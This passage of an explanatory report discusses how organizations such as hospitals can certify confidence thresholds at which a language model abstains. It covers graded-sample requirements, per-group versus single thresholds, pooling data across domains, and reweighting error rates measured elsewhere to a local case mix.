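| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

With 179 answers, the policy passes if it makes no more than 11 errors. With fifty groups, each group needs its own set of answers, two and a half times as large, so the total is more than a hundred times as large.

The gap between the true error rate and the limit affects how many graded answers are needed even more than the number of groups does. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, fifty groups need 13,407 answers each, or about 670,000 in all, and a single group would need more than 5,000. An organization that raises its threshold until the error rate falls from 9% to 5% gives up some coverage but can certify the policy with a small fraction of those answers.

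These calculations assume that the organization fixes the score, the groups and the order in which it will try thresholds before it draws the answers for certification. If it looks at the results and then picks the groupings that passed, the certificate is no longer valid. The calculations also assume that later questions come from the same source.

Salem and colleagues show how much local examples help in practice. They set thresholds for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, on school science questions, or on both, and then applied them to science questions, which represent the new domain. The table gives coverage by the number of graded science questions available.

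| Threshold set on | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reweighted | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Science questions only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Both pooled | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

With 25 local examples, no threshold can pass, because passing takes at least 29 examples even with no errors. With 50, local examples alone do about as well as the old threshold. With 100, they nearly double its coverage, and the gains after 250 are small. This is encouraging for a hospital with limited time, because most of the benefit came from the first hundred or so graded questions.

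Salem and colleagues' figures show pooling outperforming the same number of local examples alone at 25 and 50 examples, where local data are too scarce to certify much, although they write that it does not. With more examples, pooling lowers coverage because the many errors on MMLU-Pro keep the threshold high. The high threshold made pooling look safe here, but it would have been too low if the old questions had been easier than the new ones.

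### One threshold or several

A single threshold can keep errors within the allowed rate on average while one specialty or type of client gets far more errors than the rest. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this, but can greatly reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues measured this reduction on science questions grouped by difficulty, with no shift between the data used to set the thresholds and the data used to test them.

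| Model | One threshold: coverage, selective error | Group thresholds: coverage, selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9%, 7.0% | 47.8%, 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5%, 6.7% | 47.5%, 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4%, 5.4% | 8.4%, 2.5% |

The group policy's selective error was near 2%, so it withheld many answers that a 10% limit on overall error would have allowed. This happened because hard questions had to meet the limit by themselves instead of being averaged with easy ones. For Qwen, about 11 of the 37 points of lost coverage came from the stricter standard needed to certify several groups at once. A single threshold with equally low coverage was about as safe for the worst group, so group thresholds were mainly useful for showing how cautious to be.

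A hospital would more naturally group questions by subject than by difficulty, but this experiment provides little evidence about grouping by subject. The science questions had no subject labels. MMLU-Pro sorts its questions by subject, but the models were so inaccurate on that benchmark that, under the policy, they answered less than 2% of its questions.

Priye and colleagues found that separate thresholds can also raise coverage. In a system that recommends items by genre, with errors limited to 20%, a single threshold gave 65% coverage, while separate thresholds for two groups of genres gave 79%. When one group is more reliable than another at the same score, its threshold can safely be lower, whereas a shared threshold has to suit both. With more groups, each had fewer graded examples, and coverage eventually fell.

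An organization with too few examples for each group can merge some groups. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, choosing the best merger using every group's true error rate raised coverage by an average of 16 percentage points over making the groups equal in size. When they had to estimate the error rates from limited data, the gain shrank to half a point. Using separate data to pick among several candidate groupings raised coverage by 6 points on average but by almost nothing in the typical case. Random groupings did nearly as well, so a hospital would gain little from an elaborate search.

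The statistically best grouping may also make no sense to the people who use it. A pediatrician, for example, would learn nothing about pediatrics from a certificate for a group that combines it with billing questions. But in a test on requests to a conversational assistant, allowing groups to merge only within the same type of task cut coverage by 17 to 25 points. Priye and colleagues advise keeping legally defined groups and those that matter for fairness separate, however much this reduces coverage.

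A reasonable way to decide whether subjects need separate abstention thresholds is to start with one threshold and compare error rates across subjects at the same confidence score. If the rates are similar, setting separate thresholds would use up graded examples for little benefit. If drug-interaction answers are wrong three times as often as anatomy answers with the same score, drug interactions need their own threshold. They may need one even if the error rates match, because a wrong answer about drug interactions does more harm than one about anatomy.

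### When local testing costs too much

The main objection to this procedure is the time it takes. If a clinician takes ten minutes to grade an answer, certifying one policy for one group takes about 30 hours. Certifying fifty groups takes 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and would take more than fifty years if the true error rate were 9%. The organization may have to repeat part of the work when the developer updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt. Thirty hours is a modest amount of work for a hospital that plans to rely on the answers, but certifying every specialty separately would take too long.

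An easier option is to reuse error rates measured elsewhere and adjust them to the local mix of cases. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* proposes this for medical tests. It measures accuracy at each level of severity, from nearly 100% for clearly healthy or clearly ill patients to about 50% near the cutoff. A clinic that knows how severity is distributed among its own patients can then estimate the test's overall accuracy for them.

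Suppose another hospital found that its model was wrong on 2% of high-confidence answers, 10% of medium-confidence answers, and 30% of answers just above the abstention threshold. If 70%, 20% and 10% of its answers fell in these ranges, its selective error was 6.4%. At the same error rates, a clinic whose shares are 40%, 30% and 30% should expect a selective error of 12.8%. The clinic can find its shares from its logs with little effort, because the answers don't need to be graded.

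The paper calls its accuracy profile "truly sample-independent", which is too strong for language models. The adjustment works only if answers at each confidence level are wrong equally often on the benchmark and in the new domain. This did not hold for BERT, whose answers at a given probability were wrong more often outside Wikipedia. The reweighted threshold in the science experiment, which raised coverage from 29% to 38% without any local grades, depends on the same assumption. A clinic could check it in a day or two by grading 50 or 100 answers from the middle of the confidence range. If 25% of them are wrong instead of the expected 10%, the borrowed figures are useless there.

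Many organizations could grade a model's answers through work they already do. If clinicians review every answer before a patient sees it, each review can serve as a grade, and the first few hundred will show whether the policy can safely run with less supervision. The reviewers would also have to see at least a random sample of the answers the policy withheld. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may agree with it too readily, so some should write down their own answer before looking.
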